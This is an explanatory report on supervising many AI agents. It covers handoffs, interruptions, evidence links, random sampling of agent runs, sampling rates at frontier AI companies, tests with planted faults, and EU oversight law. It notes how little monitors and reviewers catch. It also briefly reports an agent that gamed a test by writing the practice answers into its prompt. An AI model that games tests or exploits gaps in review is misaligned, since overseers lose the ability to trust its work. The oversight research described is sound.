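| Patient summary | Agent 7 plans to switch cooling to pump B, which has been out of service since 13:35 |
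| Action list | Get the pump's return time from maintenance, then decide on the plan |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the pump is not back and tested by 14:55, reject the plan and keep the present cooling |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming supervisor restates the problem and what they will do |

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied I-PASS at nine children's units in the United States and Canada. They compared six months before the programme with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions:

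| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that no error caused | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The figure in the third row hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

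The study had no randomly chosen comparison group. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, though the two doctors who classified each incident did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them. Without the hospital that improved most, the overall drop in errors is about 17% instead of 23%. The programme also included workshops, role-play and regular observation by senior doctors, so nobody can tell how much the format alone contributed.

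Better handovers do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine elements of the written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and the complications it examined did not change significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that the benefits are clear for doctors in training but need more study among experienced ones.

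The findings apply most directly to one human supervisor handing over to another. They apply less well to an agent briefing a person, because a doctor has usually seen the patient and can answer questions from memory, while a coordinating agent may have read only other agents' summaries. Asking the receiver to restate the briefing still seems worthwhile, because a supervisor can press "approve" without understanding a plan but would struggle to restate the problem with pump B without having noticed it. At the hospitals' pace, a handover for twelve agents would take half an hour, so supervisors might reserve the full format for agents with open decisions.

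### Four ways to interrupt

Catching up becomes necessary when messages wait, but delivering them all immediately would stop the operator from doing anything else. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes the choices with an example close to this one. A person is steering a drone while eight software agents look for news that could affect its mission:

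| Method | What happens when an agent finds something |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The person has to stop steering and deal with it |
| Negotiated | The agent announces it, and the person decides when to respond |
| Mediated | Another program decides when to pass it on |
| Scheduled | It waits for a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes |

To compare them, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they caught figures jumping from a building. Simple matching questions interrupted the players 80 times in each four-and-a-half-minute round. Each question hid the game, which kept running. The mediator held questions back while many figures were in the air, and the schedule released them every 25 seconds.

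The negotiated method was best overall, though the immediate one was slightly better at getting questions answered promptly. In an example McFarlane gives, one player caught 80 of 118 figures without any questions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with either the immediate or the mediated one, and 39 with the scheduled one.

All the questions in the game were equally important, so the experiment did not test a mediator that could distinguish urgent messages from trivial ones. A coordinator that reads the messages might do better than one that only measures how busy the person is. But McFarlane also cites the objection that supervising the mediator becomes a new job. With the negotiated method, people may postpone a message without realising how urgent it is, so the announcement should include the deadline and the consequence of missing it.

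### When a message is worth an interruption

A designer can let a message wait unless delaying it is expected to do more harm than interrupting the person would. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, whose work on alerts took account of how critical a message is, how long it would otherwise wait, what the person is attending to and how disruptive an interruption would be.

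Suppose that at 14:10 the supervisor is busy with a test until 14:40, and an interruption would cost the equivalent of five minutes' work. Two messages are waiting:

- **The conflict over pump B.** Waiting until 14:40 would raise the chance of a failed switch from 5% to 25%. A failed switch would cost four hours, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.20 × 240 = 48 minutes.
- **A question about the format of a report.** Agent 4 would stand idle for 30 minutes. If the supervisor values an agent's minute at a twentieth of their own, waiting costs 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 minutes.

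The pump message should interrupt the supervisor, and the question about the report should wait. The estimates are rough, but the decision to interrupt would change only if the estimate of the added risk were nearly ten times too high. If the supervisor were handling an emergency and an interruption were equivalent to losing an hour, the coordinator should send the pump message to a deputy instead.

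The rule counts only the additional harm from waiting. Permanently losing a file may be serious, but learning about it half an hour later might do no further harm. Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can estimate its harm. Agent 7, for example, has no information about the pump, so it would describe its request as a routine approval.

Whether to interrupt also depends on which other messages are waiting. If four agents each had a question like agent 4's, waiting would lose six minutes in total, more than one interruption would. The coordinator should then present all four questions together, even though none would justify an interruption by itself. *Calm Agent* (2026), which describes a prototype that keeps agents' requests at the edge of the screen, warns, however, that grouping requests may delay an urgent decision and that giving one task priority makes the others easy to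 overlook.

### When agents should ask

An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask a person, or get on with other parts of its task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Let *p* be the probability that the information is somewhere in the records, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

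*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, then 21%, 14% and 8%. After a few failures, asking becomes the better choice.

An agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each agent's question in isolation is optimal, because the best order depends on everything else in the queue. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

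Their model assumes that agents know what information they lack, unlike agent 7, and can estimate the probabilities. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with eight models on customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Each question used between one and three units of the user's attention, with more used if it was hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer itself. With a limit of one to three questions, the total attention used fell by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. Having the agent check each question against a record of earlier answers reduced the attention used by another 13%.

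Telling agents to ask sparingly had a much smaller effect than limiting their questions. It reduced the average cost from 29.5 to 24.9 on a scale of 100, compared with 13.7 under the limits. However, a language model played the users, and each session involved only one agent. With twelve agents, a limit of three questions each would still allow 36. An agent that reaches its limit also continues without an answer, which may be acceptable for a shopping task but not for a cooling system. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the task's rules required, and approvals in a plant would need the same exemption.

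### Pausing, muting and queueing

However well agents choose their moments, operators sometimes need to stop the flow themselves. *Human Authority*, another companion page to Hildebrandt's design, describes controls for this, each of which has a risk that designers should plan for:

| Control | Effect | Risk | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all | Stops all agents' output at once | The plant keeps changing, so the agents' information grows old | Make agents check their data again before they resume |
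| Mute one | Silences a single agent | The muted agent may have the one message that matters | End the mute automatically and let urgent messages through |
| Queue | Holds messages until the operator releases them | Messages may be out of date on release | Recheck or withdraw old messages and show deadlines |

If the supervisor had muted agent 3 at 13:30 to concentrate on something else, the note about pump B would have gone unread. Muting it would have been reasonable, since maintenance updates are usually routine. A queue carries a similar risk, because a message from 13:20 that pump B is available would be wrong if the supervisor released the message at 14:00.

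Hildebrandt regards the pause as more than an emergency stop. The operator can freeze the agents, inspect the evidence, ask for a summary and then restart the work with a question to one agent. The supervisor at 14:10, for example, might ask agent 7 to check pump B again.

Another control is an approval gate, which blocks any safety-significant action until a person confirms it. *Human Authority* distinguishes such a gate from an instruction telling the model to ask first, which makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The gate should require a signal that the agent cannot produce. The surrounding software should also enforce pausing and muting, so that they work even when an agent disregards its instructions.

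## Links to the evidence and random checks

An operator who does not read everything can still test what the interface shows. The operator can follow a link from a claim to the part of the trace that supports it, which helps when they already have a claim in mind. They can also read randomly chosen runs, whether or not anything looks wrong, which can reveal problems nobody suspected.

### What a link should carry

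Suppose that the supervisor in the invented plant sees "pump B available" in agent 7's plan and clicks on it. A link to the top of agent 7's trace would be of little use, because the supervisor would still have to search for the reading. A usable link opens the exact step and shows four things:

| Item | For "pump B available" | What the supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Pump B's status record in the plant data | Whether this is the right source |
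| Time | 13:20 | Whether the reading is recent enough |
| Query | "Current status of pump B" | What the agent asked and did not ask |
| Version | The record as it stood at 13:20 | Whether the record has changed since |

Suppose agent 7 read a record that said "available", and the record later changed to "out of service". If the link opened the live record, the supervisor might think the agent had misread it. A saved copy alone would not show that the record had changed. The link should therefore open the saved copy and mark that a newer version exists. For code, the saved copy is the files as they were when the agent ran its tests.

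A link should also quote the words that support the claim, so that a program can check them. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers looked for certain kinds of problem in 500 failed agent runs and kept an excerpt and a step location for each one they found. A program then compared all 1,128 quoted fragments with the source. This check can catch invented quotations with little effort, but it does not establish that a quotation supports the claim.

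### What a link cannot show

The link in agent 7's plan would lead to a real reading of the right pump, but agent 7 never made the second check, so there is nothing to link to for that step.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake in systems that look up documents before answering. A reader can discover that an answer contradicts a passage the system found by comparing the two. But if the system never found the relevant passage, a reader who follows every link in the answer may find nothing wrong.

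Searching the traces for an omission is also awkward, because a search can't match text that isn't there. Manglik and colleagues tell the agents reading the traces to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, search for that, and compare groups of runs. In the plant, a program could look for a pump reading in the 15 minutes before each plan and list the plans without one, but somebody would first have to think of the missing step.

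### How much faster people find evidence

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people can find things in a trace. AgentGUI, developed at ETH Zürich, shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows separate views of the agent's activity, time use, files and terminal commands.

Eight people each answered questions about two recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one and the Hermes Dashboard, the agent software's own viewer, for the other. Half of them used AgentGUI first. The four runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. In two, an agent trained a program to classify medical images. In the other two, it tried to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical exam questions. Each run had 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how long it had taken, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong.

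| Measure | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The two programs contained the same categories of information, so the gain probably came from how AgentGUI arranged it. People saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one person scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

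The experiment tested whether participants could look things up, which is easier than noticing a problem. They knew what to look for, and they knew from the quiz where to find it. In one recorded run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. The results do not show whether people would have noticed this without a question to guide them. Participants also did not supervise live agents, let alone several at once, which Zhao and colleagues leave for future work.

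AgentGUI also has a "manager", a model that divides a task into criteria, gathers evidence for each, and sends the agent back to work if it finds a gap. In a separate test without human participants, one such audit raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring checked only whether the required files existed.

### How developers choose what to open

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents live, and most of their checking came afterwards. Several kinds of evidence influenced what they read closely, and each can mislead:

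| Evidence | How developers used it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | If the plan was good, they paid little attention to the steps in between | The agent departed from its plan |
| Test results | They looked for problems where tests failed | No test covers the defect |
| A quick look | They skimmed function names, changed files and the agent's summary | The error is inside a function with a sensible name |
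| Length of the run | They suspected trouble when a run was unusually long | The agent made its mistake quickly |
| Their own knowledge | They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | They are least able to spot errors there |
| A second agent | One developer felt more confident when two agents agreed | Both agents made the same mistake |

The stakes mattered too. One developer read every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but a supervisor would probably still overlook agent 7, because its plan looks sound, its run was short and no test failed.

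Passing tests can hide many problems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures among 1,030 agent runs, all confirmed by manual review. The researchers chose tasks partly because they resembled earlier failures, so this share does not estimate the rate in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, an operator has to choose which runs to check regardless of how they look.

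### The chance of meeting a bad run

If a share *p* of all runs is bad, a run chosen at random is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such runs are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one bad run = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of runs are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one bad run. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs, because the chance that *n* runs include no bad ones is 0.99ⁿ, which is at most 0.05 when *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

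Reviewers can also read a bad run without recognising it. If they recognise a share *r* of bad runs, the probability of finding one in each random check is *p* × *r*, which replaces *p* in the formula. With *r* at 50%, the reviewer needs 598 runs. A rate of 50% is not especially pessimistic, since participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of silent defects.

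| Share of runs that are bad | Reviews for a 95% chance, recognising every bad run | Reviews for a 95% chance, recognising half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Nobody could read 299 long traces in full, but a reviewer could ask three questions about each run. This would take about 22 hours at AgentGUI's 90 seconds per question, and 36 hours at the dashboard's speed. Good links therefore make random checks much faster. However, three questions will miss some problems, so the number of runs needed shifts towards the figures in the last column.

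### When a sample contains no errors

A small sample often contains no bad runs at all. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to the statistician Hanley. It comes from finding the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

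(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 random runs, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. It may be far lower, but 100 runs are too few to show that.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who considered keyhole operations safe because their own patients had suffered no disasters. The published series that the paper examined reported no blood-vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb, but some series were so small that the risk could have been as high as 12 in 100. Similarly, a team whose first 25 agent runs all went well could still have a failure rate as high as 12 in 100.

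The 3% limit holds only if the reviewer misses nothing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the limit by the lowest share of bad runs that the reviewer can be relied on to recognise. For a reviewer who recognises half, the limit after 100 clean runs is 6%. The runs also need to be independent and representative. A hundred runs from an afternoon when no equipment changed status would provide little evidence about how agents handle stale readings.

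### Dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged runs

Operators have good reason to review flagged runs first, since a larger share of them are bad. But reviewing only flagged runs doesn't show what the flags miss. If an operator reads all 118 flagged runs out of 1,000 and finds 72 bad ones, the other 882 could still all be good or all be bad.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this formally. They show that an operator who wants to rule out *m* bad runs among *N* unflagged ones has to review a number of them roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *m*, no matter how the operator chooses which runs to review.

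The figures above come from the earlier example of a detector that catches 90% of bad runs, when 8% of all runs are bad. It leaves eight bad runs among the 882 without a flag. If the operator has time for 60 reviews per shift and picks runs at random within each group, the expected results are:

| Flagged runs reviewed | Unflagged runs reviewed | Bad runs found among flagged | Bad runs found among unflagged |
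|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| 45 | 15 | 27 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 0.27 |

Reading unflagged runs is a very inefficient way to find bad ones, so its value lies in measuring the flags. With the 45–15 split, the operator finds about nine fewer bad runs per shift. After 20 shifts, they have reviewed 300 of 17,640 unflagged runs. Suppose that three were bad:

- **Bad runs among the unflagged:** 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.9%.
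- **Bad runs missed:** 1% of 17,640 ≈ 176, with an interval of about 36 to 510.
- **Bad runs flagged:** 61% of 2,360 flags ≈ 1,440.
- **Share of bad runs caught:** 1,440 ÷ (1,440 + 176) ≈ 89%, with an interval of about 74% to 98%.

The estimate is close to the true 90%, and the interval rules out a detector that misses half of the bad runs, but not one that misses a fifth. The calculation also requires the operator to choose flagged runs at random, because reading only the most alarming ones would make the share of real flags look too high.

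The right split between reviewing flagged and unflagged runs varies by team. It seems reasonable to review more unflagged runs when an agent or detector is new, and fewer once the upper limit on missed runs is acceptable.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, shows how wide the intervals are in practice. Initial filtering left 780 records, and human reviewers confirmed 264 of them as relevant faults. Reviewers then read a sample of 600 excluded records and found four more. That suggests the filter missed about 45 faults among all the excluded records, but the interval runs from 14 to 111, so the filter may have kept anywhere from 70% to 95% of the faults.

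A low error rate among unflagged runs does not prove that the flags work. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity for reviewed and unreviewed answers that also fits flagged and unflagged runs:

error rate among unflagged runs = base rate × (1 − share of bad runs caught) ÷ (1 − share of runs flagged)

In the example, 0.08 × 0.1 ÷ 0.882 ≈ 0.9% of the unflagged runs are bad. If only 0.8% of all runs were bad to begin with, a detector that flagged runs at random would leave a slightly lower share, 0.8%. Operators should therefore compare detectors on the same set of runs.

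### Choosing and reading the sample

An operator could divide unflagged runs into groups, such as runs with and without irreversible actions, and review a larger share of the riskier group. The operator then has to weight each group by its actual size when calculating the overall estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that dividing human reviews unevenly between groups can reduce the number needed by up to 12.9% when a model's judgements are much more informative in one group than in the other. This reduction is modest, so the main reason to divide reviews unevenly is to check more of the runs where mistakes would do serious harm.

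Reviewers should not know whether a run has a flag. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer chose 90 traces partly because of their automatic flags and could see the automatic labels while reading. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step. The paper acknowledges that this procedure favours agreement and that the result applies only to the traces reviewed. An interface could avoid both problems by drawing runs at random and showing flagged and unflagged runs in one queue, without labels.

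### Rare disasters and changed agents

Random checks can limit how often something happens, but they offer little protection against a single severe event. If one run in 10,000 deletes an important database, a random sample of 300 runs has a 3% chance of including that run, and the reviewer would probably read it after the deletion. Approval gates are a better safeguard against such actions.

A clean sample also applies only to the agents and tasks it came from. If a company replaces the model, last week's 299 good runs are no longer evidence of an upper limit on the error rate. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that newer models can break agent workflows, which forced some teams to keep older models running alongside the newer ones. A change to the flags also calls for a new sample. If the operator uses missed runs to improve a detector, the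 detector will probably catch those runs, so they aren't a fair test of it.

### What organisations do

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in regular or pilot use. All the teams that used a model as judge combined it with human review. Answers with low confidence scores went to experts, and people checked a random sample of those with high scores. One of these teams had agents prepare requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. Mistakes in these requests may be noticed only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals, so checking answers that seem fine is valuable.

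Reviewing deliberately chosen runs is better than random checks for finding out why runs fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading the 20 most recent failed runs from start to finish, along with apparent successes that skipped verification, and noting the first mistake that changed the outcome. It then recommends expanding the review to about 100 runs from different tasks, models and conditions. This sample can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is among all runs, because it isn't random.

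At the largest AI companies, people read a tiny share of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, people reviewed only 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding runs.

All 50 of the Anthropic transcripts were flagged, so reading them cannot show how much the monitors miss. Reading 50 random unflagged transcripts a week instead would cover 2,600 in a year. If none contained a problem, the rate of problems among unflagged transcripts would be below about 0.12%. But Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so more than 50,000 a week could still contain one.

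The reviewers' miss rate is also unknown, because neither company has published a test of it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws among the runs and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security in the United States similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

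## How an interface is tested before people rely on it

Testers can plant known flaws to test a whole interface, not just its monitors. They run a realistic shift with many agents, introduce the flaws, and record which ones the operator notices, how soon, and how confident the operator is.

### A test shift with twelve agents

The invented plant could run such a test in its training simulator.

Testers can run a test shift with either recorded or live agents. A recording gives every supervisor the same shift, but it doesn't change if a supervisor asks agent 7 to check pump B again. Live agents respond to such requests, but each supervisor then gets a different shift. As a workable compromise, testers can replay the routine work and prepare alternative continuations for the few decisions that matter.

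**Planting faults.** The failures that Hildebrandt expects in conversations between agents suggest what to plant:

| Failure | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Stale answer | Agent 7 plans with a reading from before pump B went out of service |
| False consensus | Three agents agree on the cause of an alarm, but all rely on one agent's guess |
| Lost correction | A supervisor corrects an agent, and the next summary omits the correction |
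| Conflicting advice | Two agents recommend incompatible procedures |
| Silent agent | An agent stops responding but stays on the list of participants |

For each fault, the testers write down when the evidence first appears in the records and what counts as noticing it. They should also include sound plans in the test that look suspicious, such as one based on an old reading of a valve that nobody has touched since. Otherwise a supervisor who challenged everything would get a perfect score.

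**Removing the operator.** The supervisor starts at 12:30, handles the usual phone calls and paperwork, leaves at 13:15 and returns at 14:10. Pump B goes out of service at 13:35, while the supervisor is away, so the supervisor can learn of it only from the interface or a colleague.

**Stopping the screen.** At 14:15, the testers freeze the simulation for a SAGAT test with six questions, two for each level of situation awareness. The supervisor also states how likely each answer is to be right. One invented supervisor might respond like this:

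| Level | Question | Correct answer | Supervisor's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agent is waiting for your approval? | Agent 7 | Agent 7 | 95% |
| 1 | When did agent 7 last check pump B? | 13:20 | 14:10 | 80% |
| 2 | Which plans rely on information that has changed? | Agent 7's | None | 85% |
| 2 | Which agents' records contradict each other? | Agents 3 and 7 | None | 70% |
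| 3 | If you approve the plan now and pump B stays as it is, what happens at 15:00? | Pump B fails to start | Normal cooling from pump B | 90% |
| 3 | If nobody approves the plan, what happens at 15:00? | The present cooling continues | The present cooling continues | 90% |

The third question could alert the supervisor to the fault, so testers should measure detection in sessions without a freeze, or stop counting detections of that fault once they have asked about it.

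Because SAGAT blanks the screens, it also tests memory. A good display might let the supervisor find the time of the pump reading in two seconds, without having to remember it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on and times the answers. Using both methods would show what supervisors know and what they can quickly find out.

### Computing the measures

The figures below are invented:

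| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a fault | Time noticed − time the evidence first appeared | 14:22 − 13:35 = 47 minutes |
| Share of faults missed | Faults missed ÷ faults planted | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% |
| False challenges | Sound plans challenged ÷ all sound plans | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Omission rate of summaries | Important items missing or too vague to act on ÷ all important items in the traces | 9 ÷ 24 ≈ 38% |
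| Time to catch up | Time after returning until scores match those of supervisors who stayed | 8 minutes |
| Overconfidence | Average confidence − share of answers correct | 85% − 33% = 52 points |

In the first row, the supervisor was away for 35 of the 47 minutes, so the remaining 12 are a better measure of how well the interface helped once the supervisor returned.

Missed faults have no detection time, and leaving them out of the average can make a bad interface look fast. Suppose supervisors detect four of ten faults with one interface, after five minutes on average, and nine of ten with another, after nine minutes. The first has the faster average even though supervisors missed most of the faults. Testers can avoid this by reporting the median over all faults and counting a missed fault as slower than any detected one. The first interface then has no median detection time, because the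 median falls among the missed faults.

To calculate the omission rate, somebody has to list the important items in the traces before seeing the summaries. Measuring catch-up time requires several groups of supervisors, each tested once, because answering questions helps people catch up. One group could answer two minutes after returning, another after five and another after ten.

The invented supervisor was 85% confident on average but got only two of six answers right. Testers should also compare confidence in right and wrong answers. Here the average is 93% for right answers and 81% for wrong ones, so the supervisor's doubts would help somewhat in deciding what to recheck.

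Measuring how often supervisors miss faults when using an interface takes many faults. If supervisors miss 12 of 40, the 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 18% to 45%, and it would be wider if a few people account for most of the misses. Telling an interface with a 30% miss rate from one with a 20% miss rate would take about 290 faults per interface.

### Why self-ratings cannot replace the test

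Asking supervisors to rate their own awareness is much easier than testing it, but self-ratings agree poorly with what people know. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues (2009) compared three measures in a military planning task: questions asked while the task was frozen, self-ratings afterwards, and interviews. The three measures did not correlate significantly, and only the freeze scores correlated significantly with performance. Endsley's meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), also found a gap between self-rated and tested awareness.

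A weak correlation is of little help in practice. If self-ratings and question scores follow bell curves with a correlation *r*, the one of two supervisors who reports more awareness is really the better informed with this probability:

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With *r* = 0.3, that is about 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

The weak agreement isn't surprising, since people cannot take into account a fact they don't know is missing.

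Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for testing whether people notice problems. People in the aircraft-monitoring experiment kept using instant replay even though it did not help them find more changes. Most developers preferred ParallelPilot, but the study did not test whether they could find mistakes. Ratings are still worth collecting because operators may abandon an interface they dislike.

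Question scores are also an imperfect guide to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and task performance. A supervisor might answer all six questions correctly and still approve the faulty plan under pressure, so the share of faults missed should count for more than the question score.

### What the agent studies of 2026 leave out

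None of this year's main experiments on supervising AI agents comes close to the test shift:

| Study | People | Agents at once | Length | Share of work with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 16 | About 3 | 20 minutes per project | None planted |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | 1 | 8 answers | Half |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 1 | 6 short tasks | A third with silent defects |
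| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 1, recorded | 2 recorded runs | None planted |

These choices were reasonable for first experiments and made the results easier to interpret. But none of the studies used operators trained for the job or lasted a whole shift. In Mackworth's vigilance experiment, people began to miss more signals after the first half-hour, so a 20-minute test would end before such a decline began.

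The high share of faults in these experiments may matter most. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If rarity has the same effect on people supervising agents, they will miss a larger share of faults at work than in these experiments, where many missed about half.

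Testing an interface at realistic fault rates takes a long time. If twelve agents each finish two runs an hour and 1% of runs are faulty, an eight-hour shift contains about two faults, and collecting 40 would take 21 shifts. A more practical method is to keep planting occasional faults during ordinary work, as long as the software prevents any planted plan from being carried out.

### How nuclear regulators test control rooms

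Nuclear regulators already test with trained crews. In the United States, they also make a separate check of the displays.

For the display check, reviewers compare each screen, alarm and control with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design guidelines, NUREG-0700 (current revision published January 2026). This review is quick and catches many design mistakes before anyone builds a simulator scenario. A similar guideline for agent displays might require every reading to show how old it is. But a crew can still miss a problem on a screen that follows every guideline, for instance because the age of the reading is one of 60 numbers on it.

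Regulators therefore also require evidence that people can do the job with the equipment. The commission's staff use *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) to review an applicant's whole human-factors programme, from the first analysis of tasks to monitoring after the plant opens. The main test is integrated system validation, which O'Hara defines in workshop papers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) as a performance-based test of hardware, software and personnel together.

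For the validation, crews representative of the plant's staff work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents in a realistic simulator. The testers set the pass criteria beforehand and measure the state of the plant and the crew's actions, awareness and workload. If a crew fails, the designers have to find out whether the cause was the display, the procedure, the training or the number of staff.

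A staffing study published by the NRC tested eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, four in a conventional plant setting and four in an advanced one. The researchers measured workload, awareness and teamwork repeatedly during each scenario, and found that crew size and plant type both affected performance. A test of agent interfaces could vary the number of agents per supervisor in the same way. With four crews in each setting, one unusually good crew can change the study's result considerably.

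### When the agents change after the test

A validated control room stays much the same until somebody modifies it, but an AI agent can change whenever its developer updates the model. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory also changes without any declared update, because what it has stored affects what it does next. They conclude that approval has to be ongoing. There must be conditions under which the supporting evidence expires, and somebody must be responsible for whatever remains uncertain.

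For an interface, this favours claims narrow enough that an update could make them out of date. An example might be "trained supervisors with up to twelve agents, running this model version, notice at least 80% of stale readings within ten minutes". The claim "a human supervises the agents" would still hold after any update, but only because it is so vague.

Repeating the full test after every update would be impractical, so the amount of testing could depend on the change. After a new model version, a program could rerun the planted faults in the simulated plant and check whether the flags still appear and the summaries still include the important facts. This check needs no supervisors, but the new agents have to do the work again because the old recordings show only how the old model behaved. If the results fall below an agreed limit, or the agents start to make new kinds of mistake, several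 supervisors should go back to the simulator. Adding new agent roles or assigning more agents to each person would require the full test again.

Automated checks would not show whether supervisors have adapted to an update. People learn where an agent tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete even when it reduces total errors. A supervisor who has learned to check old pump readings may not notice that a new model often misreads procedures. The plant should keep running the old version until the tests are complete, so its contract must allow this.

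### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article lists what the overseers must be able to do. The last column below is a suggestion for testing each ability and has no legal force:

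| Overseers must be able to | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Share of planted faults missed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Faulty plans approved with and without an agent's recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions about what the information means |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Share of noticed faults that the overseer corrects |
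| Stop the system safely | Time from the decision to stop until everything is in a safe state |

The article describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, but it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not change what they do. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet still missed most of the silent defects. Comparing what overseers approve with and without a recommendation would measure the bias itself.

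*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address requirements for human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists far more easily than they can confirm that a supervisor would know when to press it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Its original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late:

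- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act).
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or are one themselves (Annex I).

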